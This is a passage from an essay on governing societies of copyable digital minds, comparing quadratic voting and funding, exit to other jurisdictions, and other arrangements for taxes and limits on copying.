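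Most trials of quadratic voting give voters equal credits instead of charging them money. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives received 100 tokens each to spread over more than a hundred spending bills, and an equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. David Quarfoot and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 people on ten policies and found that quadratic votes clustered less at the extremes than answers on an ordinary rating scale. Equal credits help a minority only when people vote on several questions. If the clans voted only on the tax, everybody would spend all their credits on it and clan C would win by 100 to 12. Neither trial tested resistance to copying, because human voters cannot copy themselves.

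Quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting, has faced that problem. Gitcoin, which raises money for software projects, tops up small donations so that a project's total is ideally the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. One gift of 100 credits stays at 100, but a hundred gifts of 1 credit become 10,000. A donor could get a project the larger total by splitting 100 credits among a hundred false names, so Gitcoin has had to check who its donors are.

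### Leaving for another jurisdiction

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can choose a local government much as they choose a shop. If towns offer different taxes and services, residents move to the ones they prefer, and a bad government loses taxpayers. For digital minds, each data centre or group of centres could hold its own votes on taxes, copying and minimum shares of computing power, as long as every mind was free to leave.

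If clan C passed its 45 per cent tax and the other clans could move without losing any hardware, they would leave with their 1,100 units, and clan C would have nobody worth taxing. If moving meant losing 10 per cent of a clan's hardware, clan A would stay as long as it lost no more than that by staying, which would allow a tax of about 10 per cent. Each member of clan C would then end up with 1.9 units instead of 3.2. Human governments have faced similar pressure. The worldwide average corporate tax rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 23 per cent by the early 2020s, and economists attribute much of the fall to competition for investment.

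Exit protects owners only if they can take their wealth with them. Clan A can move its minds as files, but it must ship or sell its machines. If every buyer expects the tax to continue, the machines' price will already have fallen, and clan A bears the loss wherever it goes. Exit therefore does little to limit taxes on sites and power stations, which owners cannot move.

A mind that wants to leave must find hardware in another jurisdiction, pay for it before giving up its own, and persuade the new government to admit it. A copy that spends its whole wage on rent can't save for a deposit, so the minds with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Sending the 10^15 bits that Hanson once assumed for an upload's memory would also take about 28 hours at ten billion bits a second. In that time, friends running at 400 times human speed would live through 15 months.

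Moving also requires the new host to start the mind from a copy and the old host to delete its version. If the old host keeps its version, one mind has escaped and another is still captive. A right to leave is worth little without some way to confirm the deletion, and a dishonest host could hide a backup almost anywhere. Governments have tried to stop people leaving even when they couldn't keep copies of them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than 2.5 million people had left. Under Merkle's proposal, citizens could renounce their membership only if the system had adopted a policy that allowed it.

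Jurisdictions also need control over who comes in. If residents vote equally and anyone may enter, clan A can send 101 copies to a centre where clan C's 100 members live and win the next election there. But if every centre refuses newcomers, the freedom to leave is useless. Agreements to admit a set number of outsiders would help, as long as applicants could show that they had not left a copy at home.

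Free movement also weakens any local limit on copying. A centre that allows unlimited copies will attract lenders and employers, and its cheap labour will push down wages in other centres that trade with it. A strict centre could refuse to buy the copies' work, but it would then pay more for the same work done by others. Exit therefore works reasonably well for taxes and services whose effects stay local, but badly for copying, which lowers wages elsewhere too.

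### Comparing the five

| Arrangement | What minds vote on | What they trade | Limit on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Which hardware to auction and when to renew budgets | Hardware | Copies share their original's budget |
| Common ownership | The tax rate and the use of the revenue | The use of hardware, or machines at their declared price | No payment for each additional copy |
| Futarchy | The goal, or each citizen's satisfaction | Bets on the effects of policies | Copies share their original's weight in the goal and in any vote on it |
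| Quadratic voting | Each question, with votes they buy | Credits for votes | Each clan pays the square of its total votes |
| Many jurisdictions | The rules of each jurisdiction | Hardware and places to live | Control of entry, proof of deletion, and agreements between jurisdictions |

Within a single jurisdiction, the first four arrangements could allow unlimited copying if officials kept honest accounts. Common ownership requires the least of officials, because a government that spends the rent on shared services doesn't need to know which minds are related. Equal budgets and quadratic voting need a register of clans. So does futarchy, unless its goal doesn't depend on counting minds, as with the price of MetaDAO's token. Freedom of movement would make such a register much harder to keep, because a copy could leave for a place that keeps no records, then return and receive its own budget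 as if it were unrelated to its clan.
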